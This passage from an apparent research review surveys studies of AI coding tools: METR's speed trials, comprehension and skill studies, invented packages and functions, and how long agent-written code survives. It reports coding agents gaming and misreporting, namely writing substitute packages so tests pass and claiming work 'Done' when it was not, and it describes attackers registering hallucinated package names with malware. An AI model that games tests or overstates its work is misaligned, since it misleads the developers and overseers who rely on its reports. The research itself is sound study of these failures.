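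Developers made most of their corrections before anyone else saw the code. After review, they spent an average of 15 minutes changing pull requests written with AI and nine minutes changing the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All of them said they submitted only high-quality work. METR found that agents working alone often got the core functionality right but left out tests and documentation, so their work would not have met that standard.

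### A second trial that METR does not trust

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first trial |
| Experience | Average of 5 years on the project | Median of 10 years |
| Projects | Large and mature | 143, some of them smaller and newer |
| Tasks | 246 | Over 800 |
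| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Change in time with AI | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) | Returning developers: −18% (−38% to +9%); new developers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have saved no time. The returning developers' result is also compatible with a saving of more than a third.

After the first trial, Becker and colleagues suggested that AI would help more in small, new projects. The second trial provides weak evidence against this. The new developers, some of whom worked on such projects, had the smaller estimated gain, but the two intervals overlap heavily.

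METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The coin flip could not correct for this because developers had already chosen their tasks. Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks when they have to work by hand, the tasks they finish without AI will be quick ones, and AI will look less useful than it is.

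Agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose a programmer spends five minutes giving an agent instructions, works on something else for 40 minutes, and then checks the result for ten. The task took 15 minutes of attention but 55 minutes on the clock, and either could reasonably count as the time spent. Some developers told METR they had this problem. Others said the quality of the finished work, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they had used AI.

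METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with the participants, and calls the trial only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### How withheld tasks hide a gain

An invented example shows how large the selection effect can be. A programmer has 20 tasks that would each take two hours by hand. An agent would cut the time for ten of them by 50%, to one hour, and for the other ten by 5%, to an hour and 54 minutes. The programmer can't face doing the first ten by hand, so leaves them out of the trial.

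| | By hand | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten withheld tasks | 20 hours | 10 hours | 50% |
| Ten submitted tasks | 20 hours | 19 hours | 5% |
| All 20 tasks | 40 hours | 29 hours | 27.5% |

The trial's estimate of a 5% saving is correct for the tasks it covers, but the true average is 27.5%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 27.5%.

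This assumes the programmer is right about the withheld tasks. If AI only made those ten more pleasant and saved no time on them, the true average would be 2.5%, and the trial would have overstated the gain. This is a real possibility, given how wrong developers were about AI in the first trial.

A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks in the second trial, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developer with the largest gain saved an estimated 25%. AI would probably have saved more time on the tasks developers withheld than on those they submitted, as METR assumes, but nobody measured the withheld tasks, so no reanalysis can show how much more.

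### Refusing to work without AI

The refusals made METR's measurement of speed unreliable, but they are some of the best evidence of reliance. Developers in the second trial turned down real pay for tasks they could have chosen themselves, whereas the surveys by METR and OpenAI asked people what they would hypothetically give up to keep their tools.

The developers who refused were offered $50 an hour, a third of the $150 paid in the first trial, which may not be enough to get an experienced programmer to do something tedious. METR thinks the lower pay contributed to the refusals but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. One developer from the better-paid first trial also said they would be unlikely to join another because they would have to do half the work without AI.

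Developers can rely on a tool that doesn't save them time, as most in the first trial did when they kept using Cursor even though it had slowed the group down. The refusals therefore show that some programmers had come to dislike working without AI by late 2025, but they don't measure how much faster it made them. METR believes the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but the missing developers are probably the heaviest users.

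### When somebody else has to extend the code

Both METR trials measured time only until the developer finished a task. A programmer may save an hour by writing confusing code that later takes a colleague two extra hours to work with. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, which began in October 2024, participants added a feature to a small Java web application they had never seen before, producing 76 valid submissions. About half of these came from people using AI, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none of them handed the whole task to an agent. In the second phase, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned the submissions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

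The new developers produced 75 valid solutions. Those who had received code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the AI-assisted code may not have saved time. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the extended code either.

The experiment was too small to rule out moderate harm. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. Almost half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are estimates from memory.

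A lot of unnecessary but tidy code can raise the quality score, CodeHealth, which is a limitation when measuring AI-written code. CodeHealth comes from Borg's employer, CodeScene, and rates each file from 1 to 10 by how many known warning signs it contains, such as deeply nested conditions. The overall score is an average that gives larger files more weight. One participant told the AI to do as much as possible and added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library, while nobody working by hand added more than 660. The 10,788-line submission had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase.

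A design fault also has little time to cause trouble when the code is extended only once. In the invented shop, for example, a developer whose next task was to add a payment method might never have come across the misplaced discount rule. *Echoes of AI* is reassuring about small changes made with late-2024 tools, but it has little bearing on a large system that agents have been changing for a year.

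In the first phase of *Echoes of AI*, the median time with AI was 30.7% lower. Borg and colleagues had put people who liked AI in the AI group, so part of this may be due to differences between the people. METR found a 19% slowdown with newer tools, so better tools can't be the reason that people did better in *Echoes of AI*. A more likely reason is that these programmers were new to a small application, while METR's knew their large projects very well.

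Long experience could still help in an unfamiliar application. One participant, who had 30 years of experience but had not written Java for 15, compared the AI to a knowledgeable but lazy partner who sometimes took shortcuts. The participant found that pointing out the poor code was enough to get a better version. They had to recognise what was wrong, but hardly had to edit anything by hand.

### Knowing one's own code

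In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested whether programmers can still answer questions about code they have just produced when AI has helped. They call this ability code ownership. Their 69 participants were 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one task with tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT and another without, in random order, with up to 75 minutes for each. The two tasks for professionals and researchers were writing a program for managing gift lists and adding features to the game Snake.

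Afterwards, OpenAI's model o1 wrote questions about each person's code, such as where it checked a certain condition or why it took a certain approach. The participants could look at the code but had no other help. Martin-Lopez and colleagues then discarded the trivial or meaningless questions and marked the answers themselves.

Participants completed far more of the task with AI, with a median score of 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it. But they understood slightly less of what they had produced. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without, or roughly one more wrong answer, since each person had about eight valid questions. Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that the chance of a correct answer was about six percentage points lower with AI, after adjusting for the task, the length of the code and other differences.

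The loss was greatest where AI had helped the most. When master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch, their tests had a median completeness of 100 with AI and 42.5 without, but the students answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly with AI and 93% without. All four groups of participants tended to answer better without AI, but the study included only 14 professionals, too few to show how far experience protects against the problem. Participants seemed to work faster with AI, but this difference disappeared when Martin-Lopez and colleagues looked only at the first session, so they draw no firm conclusion about speed.

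An agent leaves a programmer less to do than Copilot's suggestions did, so the effect could be larger. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* with 54 computer science students, who had coded for an average of about five years. The students built a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files, and half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1, which was an old model by the time the study came out in July.

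The students who used the agent produced more accurate games in less time, but did much worse on questions about their code. Everyone then had to add features, such as a reset button, using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better overall because they had started from better code. Among students whose first version was equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

With the agent, students who had done poorly on a web programming test wrote games as accurate as those of the strongest students, but understood them less. A manager could not have told from the finished games alone which students would be able to fix them. Students who pasted the instructions into the prompt and accepted every edit automatically also tended to understand less, though weaker students may have been more likely to work that way.

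### Learning an unfamiliar library

Even programmers with decades of experience regularly have to learn new libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a trial at Anthropic that tested whether AI interferes with this learning. The 52 participants all used Python at least once a week, and 29 of them had coded for seven years or more. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

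Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that saw their code and could write the complete answer. Everyone had 35 minutes for two short tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code that used it, and finding errors.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of a possible 27. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

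The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice. They also had a higher average score at every level of coding experience.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of working.

| What people did | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
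|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

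The last group got the highest scores even though they let AI write the code, which suggests that a programmer can learn the library without writing the code themselves. But that group had only two people. Participants also chose how to work, so those who asked good questions may already have been better at learning.

Anthropic's summary of the trial argues that people will still need the skills to catch errors and guide AI's output. The trial supports a narrower claim, that programmers who have AI write their first code for a new library will probably be worse at finding errors in code that uses that library, at least straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with agents, which require less thought about each request.

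The trial didn't test whether programmers lose skills they already have, which Karpathy says is happening to him. An experienced programmer who delegates everything could stay good at correcting code that relies on what they already know but learn less about each new library. The share of a project they could correct well would then shrink slowly as its older parts were replaced.

Some participants in this trial, like some in METR's, were also reluctant to work without AI. In an early test run, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings before they could trust the comparison.

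### Experiments with newer tools

Research on agents has lagged behind their use. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) reviews the economic literature on AI and productivity and concludes that every study tested only completion or chat. The review overlooks the Cursor agent in METR's first trial, though that agent dated from early 2025 and developers used it on only about half of their AI tasks.

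The results are also hard to compare. Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the studies they reviewed for *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, while a typical study used five. They conclude that coding assistants can help productivity but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

Few controlled experiments have tested the newest tools. In *Beyond the Prompt*, published in September 2026, ten developers with at least three years of professional web development experience added features to a tournament-organising application. They used Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than the Claude Fable 5.2 that Willison was using in November. All ten worked with AI, so the study cannot show how long they would have taken without it. METR's second trial, which used tools from late 2025, therefore appears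 to be the latest measurement of speed for experienced developers on their own projects.

METR has considered several ways to avoid the selection effect. It could assign the tasks itself, or pay more for a shorter and stricter experiment. It could also have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

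An industrial study published in October, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), took the first of these approaches. Robotics developers at a company worked on assigned tasks over two days. On the first day, one group used an agent only in the morning and the other only in the afternoon, so that tiredness would not favour either way of working. Because the tasks were assigned, developers could not withhold those that would be tedious by hand. However, they had to move on when a task's time limit ran out, so the recorded times would understate the difference if a task would have taken five times as long without the agent.

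*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment from November, comes closer to testing correction. Participants write one program by hand and another with AI, and later look for faults the researchers planted in both and in a third program they have never seen. If they find fewer faults in the AI-assisted program than in the handwritten one, it is probably because they know it less well. But the planted faults are small bugs, so the experiment does not test whether people notice design faults.

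## Invented packages, functions and explanations

Invented package names are easier to count than anything else a model makes up. A package is ready-made code that a programmer can install with one command, usually from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). If a model recommends a package that isn't in the registry, the model has hallucinated it.

### How researchers count invented packages

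Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, ran the first large study of these names. It had four steps:

1. They collected popular questions from Stack Overflow and had a model write further coding tasks from the descriptions of widely used packages.
2. They gave these prompts to 16 models, which produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript.
3. They extracted the names of the packages that each sample needed.
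4. They looked up every name in a list of all the packages in the registry, and divided the number of missing names by the total.

The third step is the hardest, because code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. A Python program that processes images may contain `import cv2`, but the package that provides `cv2` is `opencv-python`. A researcher who looked only for a package named `cv2` could count correct code as a hallucination. Spracklen and colleagues therefore used the install commands in the output, which were uncommon, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required.

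The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of them did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source models, most of which were small. All the models dated from 2023 or early 2024 and worked without tools.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented package names and ran each one ten more times. In those runs, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never reappeared. An attacker can register a harmful package under one of the repeated names and wait for somebody to install it.

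### Whether the rate has fallen

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist. This looks slightly better than the 5.2% for commercial models in 2024, but the two studies' methods differ too much to show an improvement. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas most of the names in the earlier study came from asking the models.

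Correcting the method changed the measured rate of invented packages about as much as two years of new models did. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Churilov then removed names that no registry would accept, packages that were missing only because the list was out of date, and cases like `cv2`, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

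A model's ranking can reverse depending on whether invented packages are measured per package named or per response. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package named but the lowest per response, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

The clearest change is that the best open models now invent packages about as rarely as commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8% of its packages, which is within the commercial range, though it is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study. Small models still invent many more. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average invention rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. The average would have been 32.3% if the study had counted standard-library modules, which have no registry entry, as inventions. One of the eight, a very small Qwen model, invented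 nearly half of the packages it named.

Hallucination rates also vary by programming language. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) cover languages beyond Python and JavaScript. A single hallucination rate for "AI" is therefore of little use to a programmer. Someone running a small model on a laptop could get invented packages several times as often as someone using a leading commercial model.

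### Functions that exist but do something else

The evidence of improvement is better for functions. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on three Python packages that change often: PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They read the documentation and installed the packages to record which functions each of 29 versions contained. This let them distinguish between functions that had never existed, functions that belonged to another version, and real functions that were wrong for the job.

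The tests were the same for every model, so the results are comparable across generations. Newer GPT models consistently invented fewer functions, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026). Most of the remaining errors were calls to real functions that did something else.

In the invented shop, suppose the project has a function called `countPurchases` that counts items, not orders. If an agent uses it for the discount, the function exists and the code compiles, but a customer who once bought ten mugs in a single order wrongly gets 5% off.

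Models also confused versions. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same between versions and 86.1 on those that had changed. When models listed a function's inputs from memory, generally 6% to 14% of those inputs belonged to a different version. Telling a model which version the project used did not help. Describing what the missing function does raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, although part of this gain may have come from a clearer request.

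### Why agents deliver fewer invented names

These studies tested models without the tools that agents have. An agent can search the project, read documentation, compile the code and run the tests, so fewer invented names reach the programmer, even if the model produces as many as before.

In the study of eight models, adding relevant reference material to the prompt cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%.

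Error messages probably also help agents correct their own mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 for problems that made the developer object. Among problems with a recorded outcome, agents fixed about 20% of malformed commands without being told, compared with 3% of all problems. A malformed command usually fails at once, so the agent finds out before the developer has to say anything.

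None of these studies measured how many invented names get past an agent's checks. The number is probably small, since programmers' recent accounts and surveys rarely mention them. But the checks can miss mistakes, because an agent looks something up only if it detects that it might be wrong. As Cipollone and colleagues point out, an outdated function that still runs gives no sign of a problem.

Checking code without running it can also miss many problems. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a study in which 90% of projects passed an automatic search for missing packages, but only 38% passed a test that tried to load them.

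A package that installs successfully may still be the wrong one or unsafe. Churilov found 2,282 package names that models had invented, and within about six months somebody had registered 25 of them, at least one with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

Tests can pass even when a required package is missing, because an AI agent may write a substitute for it. Matter gave agents projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. When one setup tool had no rule against substitutes, the agent wrote one that made the tests pass in all 16 runs. With a rule in the prompt, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler tool that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, agents did this in none of 16 runs. The number of runs is small, but the results suggest that agents need an acceptable way to report that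 they can't finish the task.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets 5% of its calls to functions and packages wrong, and a task needs ten calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If automatic checks catch and repair 95% of the errors, 0.25% of calls are still wrong, and the chance of at least one remaining error falls to 1 − 0.9975^10, or about 2.5%.

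| Calls | Errors caught by checks | Chance of at least one remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 40% |
| 10 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% |
| 200 | 95% | 39% |

The last row shows that, even with good checks, an agent that writes 200 calls is almost as likely to leave an error as an unchecked model that writes ten. A single file can contain hundreds of calls.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that invents a function may use it for all ten calls. In the extreme case, the calls are either all right or all wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 5%, rather than the 40% for independent errors, and one failed test could reveal all ten errors.

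The example also assumes that repairs introduce no new errors and that checks catch every kind of error equally well. In practice, running the code exposes nearly every invented function it reaches, but far fewer real functions used for the wrong job. The remaining 2.5% would therefore mostly be errors that are harder to notice.

### Claims that the work is done

Compilers and tests check code, but not what an agent says about it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 agent reports with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. The accuracy figures they give for their automatic detector imply that about one in five individual claims had one of these faults.

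The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions. Tang and colleagues, who used the same collection, note that its sessions date from January to April 2026 and mostly involve Claude models. The 37% does not measure how many tasks were left unfinished, because an agent may claim more than it has checked and still be right.

Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Another raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100 results, so nothing changed.

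Sorting out such a claim took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These times don't include the user's reading and thinking.

Other studies find very different rates because they count different things. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and harness small projects in which a shortcut would look like finished work. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and then claimed the job was done. The tasks were short, with one-line instructions, and an agent could exaggerate in other ways without being counted as a failure.

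It is also unclear whether false reports are becoming more common. They made up 23% of the problems that Tang and colleagues found, and this share rose over time. But the total number of problems per message fell, so false reports per message could have either risen or fallen.

The rise is not statistically significant in code-editor sessions alone or in command-line sessions alone. Part of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where false reports were a larger share of the problems. The study also misses every false report that the developer believed.

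An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

A second model can find many false claims if it is given the records and told what to look for. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. With instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had identified, it caught 87%, and about 9% of its flags were wrong.

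### Wrong causes and unstated assumptions

False explanations of bugs are harder to catch because a program can work, or at least compile, even if the explanation is wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an audio player made no sound. The agent said one component was producing a stream with no audio in it, and wrote a replacement. The replacement compiled, but this showed only that the code was valid. The agent had never tested the original component separately from the rest of the player.

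Wrong diagnoses of this sort accounted for 12% of the problems in Tang and colleagues' sessions. The most common cause was that the agent acted before gathering enough information. Asking the agent for an experiment that could disprove its explanation is therefore more useful than asking whether it is sure. Somebody may have to check the experiment too, as Luu's example of a fabricated bug reproduction shows.

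Misreading what the developer wanted was more common, accounting for 27% of problems. In 44% of these cases, the developer had left something important out of the request, and the agent had filled the gap with something plausible. One developer asked for a long list to be split into pages and got a list that kept loading as the user scrolled.

An unstated assumption isn't strictly a hallucination, since the agent hasn't referred to anything that doesn't exist. But tests written by the same agent will often miss it because they contain the same assumption. If the shop's agent assumes that cancelled orders count towards the ten, it will probably write a test that counts them, and the test will pass. Karpathy describes the same problem when he complains that models build on wrong assumptions without checking them.

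### Why benchmarks and experience can disagree

Benchmark scores may not predict which model will give a programmer fewer false explanations. Luu found that Claude Opus 4.8 made up bad explanations much more often than GPT-5.5 when both worked on real problems. A handful of other programmers, including some who preferred Claude, had noticed the same difference between recent Opus and GPT models. Yet Opus scored far above GPT on two benchmarks of how well models detect false information or avoid making things up.

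Luu says the programmers may have had bad luck in a small number of tries or may have been using Opus badly, but thinks a more likely explanation is that the benchmarks measure something else.

Luu does not name the benchmarks, but BullshitBench resembles one of them and shows how this could happen. According to Arena, it consists of 100 nonsense questions about subjects such as software, law and medicine, and three other models grade whether each answer challenges the false premise. Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 series did far better than any other company's models. But the false statement in this test comes from the user, whereas in Luu's debugging sessions it came from the model, so a model could do well on the test and still invent explanations of its own.

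*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* supports this reading. When a user insisted on something that contradicted the project's documentation, Claude Code never went along without pointing this out, while Codex went along without mentioning it in all six replies. This agrees with the benchmark ranking. It doesn't contradict Luu, who was describing a different kind of error and whose comparison included some older models.

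The length of the task may also matter. In Luu's single-prompt test, which asked for a program that plays the card game Lost Cities, Opus did substantially better than GPT. When Luu directed both through the much longer job of building a strong game-playing program, GPT seemed to do better, because Opus kept inventing explanations and needed more prodding to stay on track. On a long task, a false explanation can misdirect all the later work, which a single-prompt test is unlikely to reveal.

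## How much AI-written code is deleted or reworked

A fault that the agent's checks and the programmer both miss may be discovered later, when somebody has to delete or rewrite the code. Researchers can count deletions and rewrites in editor logs and project histories without relying on anyone's memory, but finding out why the code changed is much harder.

### Two years of editor logs

*Evolving with AI* (2026) is a study by Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues at JetBrains and the University of California, Irvine. They used logs from JetBrains code editors, covering October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, to October 2024. They compared 400 people who used JetBrains' AI Assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 who never used it. Assistants at the time mostly offered completion and chat. The researchers also asked 62 professional programmers who used AI what had changed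 in their work, and 53 of them had at least six years of professional experience.

| | Monthly growth, AI users | Monthly growth, non-users | What the 62 believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% were more productive; 56% spent less time coding |
| Deletions, including undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edited their code more, 6% less |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% used more outside code, 19% less |
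| Debugging sessions | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% wrote better code, 10% worse |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switched context more, 21% less |

By the end of the 24 months analysed, the average AI user was typing about 13,500 more characters and making about 2,300 more deletions a month than at the start. For non-users, the increases were about 1,700 characters and 175 deletions.

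Deletions also grew faster relative to typing among AI users, who made roughly one extra deletion for every six extra characters, while non-users made one for every ten. These ratios don't measure the share of code that people threw away, because one deletion can be a single backspace or an undo that removes a whole function. Sergeyuk and colleagues also could not separate deletions of AI-written code from deletions of code the programmer wrote.

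They conclude that programmers noticed the gain in productivity but little else. I think the contrast is weaker for editing, because although half of the 62 respondents saw no change, nearly seven times as many reported more editing as reported less. The survey and the logs also covered different samples, so comparing them cannot show that any particular person was mistaken.

It is hard to judge code quality from the debugging result. Both groups typed more, so both started the debugger less often per character. Also, a programmer who pastes an error message into an AI chat may not start the debugger at all.

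Part of the difference between the groups probably comes from how Sergeyuk and colleagues chose them. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months, while non-users had to be active only in October 2022 and October 2024 and could have programmed very little in between. The AI users were also more active in general. Some of the "non-users" may have been using ChatGPT or another assistant outside the editor.

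### Comparing changes instead of totals

An invented example shows how a comparison group helps. Programmers who adopt an assistant go from deleting 100 lines a month to deleting 180. Over the same months, programmers who don't adopt it go from 100 to 120. Deletions rose by 80 among the adopters, but they would probably have risen by 20 anyway, so 60 of the 80 are associated with adoption:

(180 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 60

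Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the assistant, the adopters would have changed as much as everyone else. If they took up the assistant because they were about to start a large new project, the project could explain some or all of the 60. Researchers usually check whether the two groups were changing by similar amounts before adoption. Similar changes make the assumption more believable but can't prove it.

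Awan (2026) used the method to study 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agent activity began, and compared them with 228 developers from projects without agent activity. The developers' pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. All three measures of testing improved slightly, and coding effort stayed about the same.

Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. They changed in the same way in the control projects, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development rather than to agents.

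Those wider trends may partly reflect AI use, because a developer in the control group could have used a chatbot every day without leaving any sign of it in the project. The longer descriptions are also ambiguous, because an agent could have written them.

### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

At Carnegie Mellon University, He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied the same idea to whole projects. They found 806 open-source projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The analysis had two steps:

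1. Using only months without Cursor, they estimated what each project would have looked like in each later month, based on its usual level, the general trend and other characteristics.
2. They subtracted this estimate from what happened.

In the first month after adopting an AI coding assistant, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis tools, which flag suspicious patterns in code, rose by 30% and stayed high. Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code's branches and conditions are to follow, rose by 42% and also stayed high. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

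Larger projects have more warnings and complexity. In a second model that accounted for size and pace of work, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%. Most of the extra complexity therefore came from there being more code. The remaining 9% suggests the code was also somewhat more complicated than it needed to be.

Complexity seems to slow later work. In the model, lines added in the next month vary with complexity to the power of −0.718. If complexity doubles, lines added fall by about 39%, since 2^−0.718 is about 0.61. He et al. report a 64.5% fall, but 64.5% is the increase that a positive exponent would give.

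These results come mostly from small projects, with a median of three contributors, and every project adopted Cursor before the release of the models that Willison and others credit with making agents reliable. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor. Some projects may have stopped using it within weeks, which would help explain why output rose only briefly.

### How long agents' code survives

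GitClear, a company that sells measurements of programmers' work, popularized the worry that AI-written code doesn't last. In its report, Harding (2024) defined churn as the percentage of lines reverted or updated less than two weeks after they were written. He projected that churn would double from 2021 to 2024.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether code from agents is "disposable" in this sense. It followed nearly 649,000 lines in 215 projects until the end of 2025, using AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub up to August of that year. It counted a line as modified when anyone changed or deleted it for any reason.

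| Who wrote the code | Lines modified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Humans | 34.5% |
| Supervised agents (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) | 24.1% |
| Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks for a team | 38.0% |

A line written by a supervised agent was about 24% less likely to be modified at any given time than a human-written line in the same project. Devin's lines were not clearly more or less likely to be modified than human ones.

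The percentages give every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues show the effect of this choice with a hypothetical project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When they counted lines equally in the real data, the difference between agents and humans was no longer statistically significant.

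In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), the same team, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, analysed almost the same code in 88 ways to see how much such choices affect the answer. For supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result depended on them. Across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. But lines in one project tend to change together, for example when a team deletes a 1,000-line file. After allowing for this, only three of the 22 analyses found that difference, which is no more than chance would produce.

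Their figures for the first two weeks are the closest to GitClear's definition of churn. In that time, people modified 8.3% of the lines written by supervised agents, 12.0% of those written by Devin and 9.6% of those written by humans. These studies track code only after a project accepts it, so they leave out code that reviewers rejected or programmers discarded earlier.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 active open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Lines written by AI agents were 11% more likely than human lines to be changed or removed at any given time, but the uncertainty interval runs from 15% less likely to 45% more likely. Projects differed enormously, which may be why the average result is inconclusive.

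### How often agents' code needs a fix

Agents' code lasts about as long as human code, but people seem to change it for different reasons. Xia and Miller sorted the later changes by purpose and found that agents' lines received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than human lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed only 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found a similar gap for whole pull requests. An automatic search showed that 22.9% of agents' merged pull requests were followed within 30 days by a fix that touched the same file. Two people compared a sample of these fixes with the original changes, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. Only 4.5% of agents' pull requests had a fix that repaired the original change, so the automatic search had overstated the repair rate about fivefold.

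While the data covered both groups, 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of humans' needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39). An urgent bug would show up in the first month, but the discount rule in the wrong file probably wouldn't.

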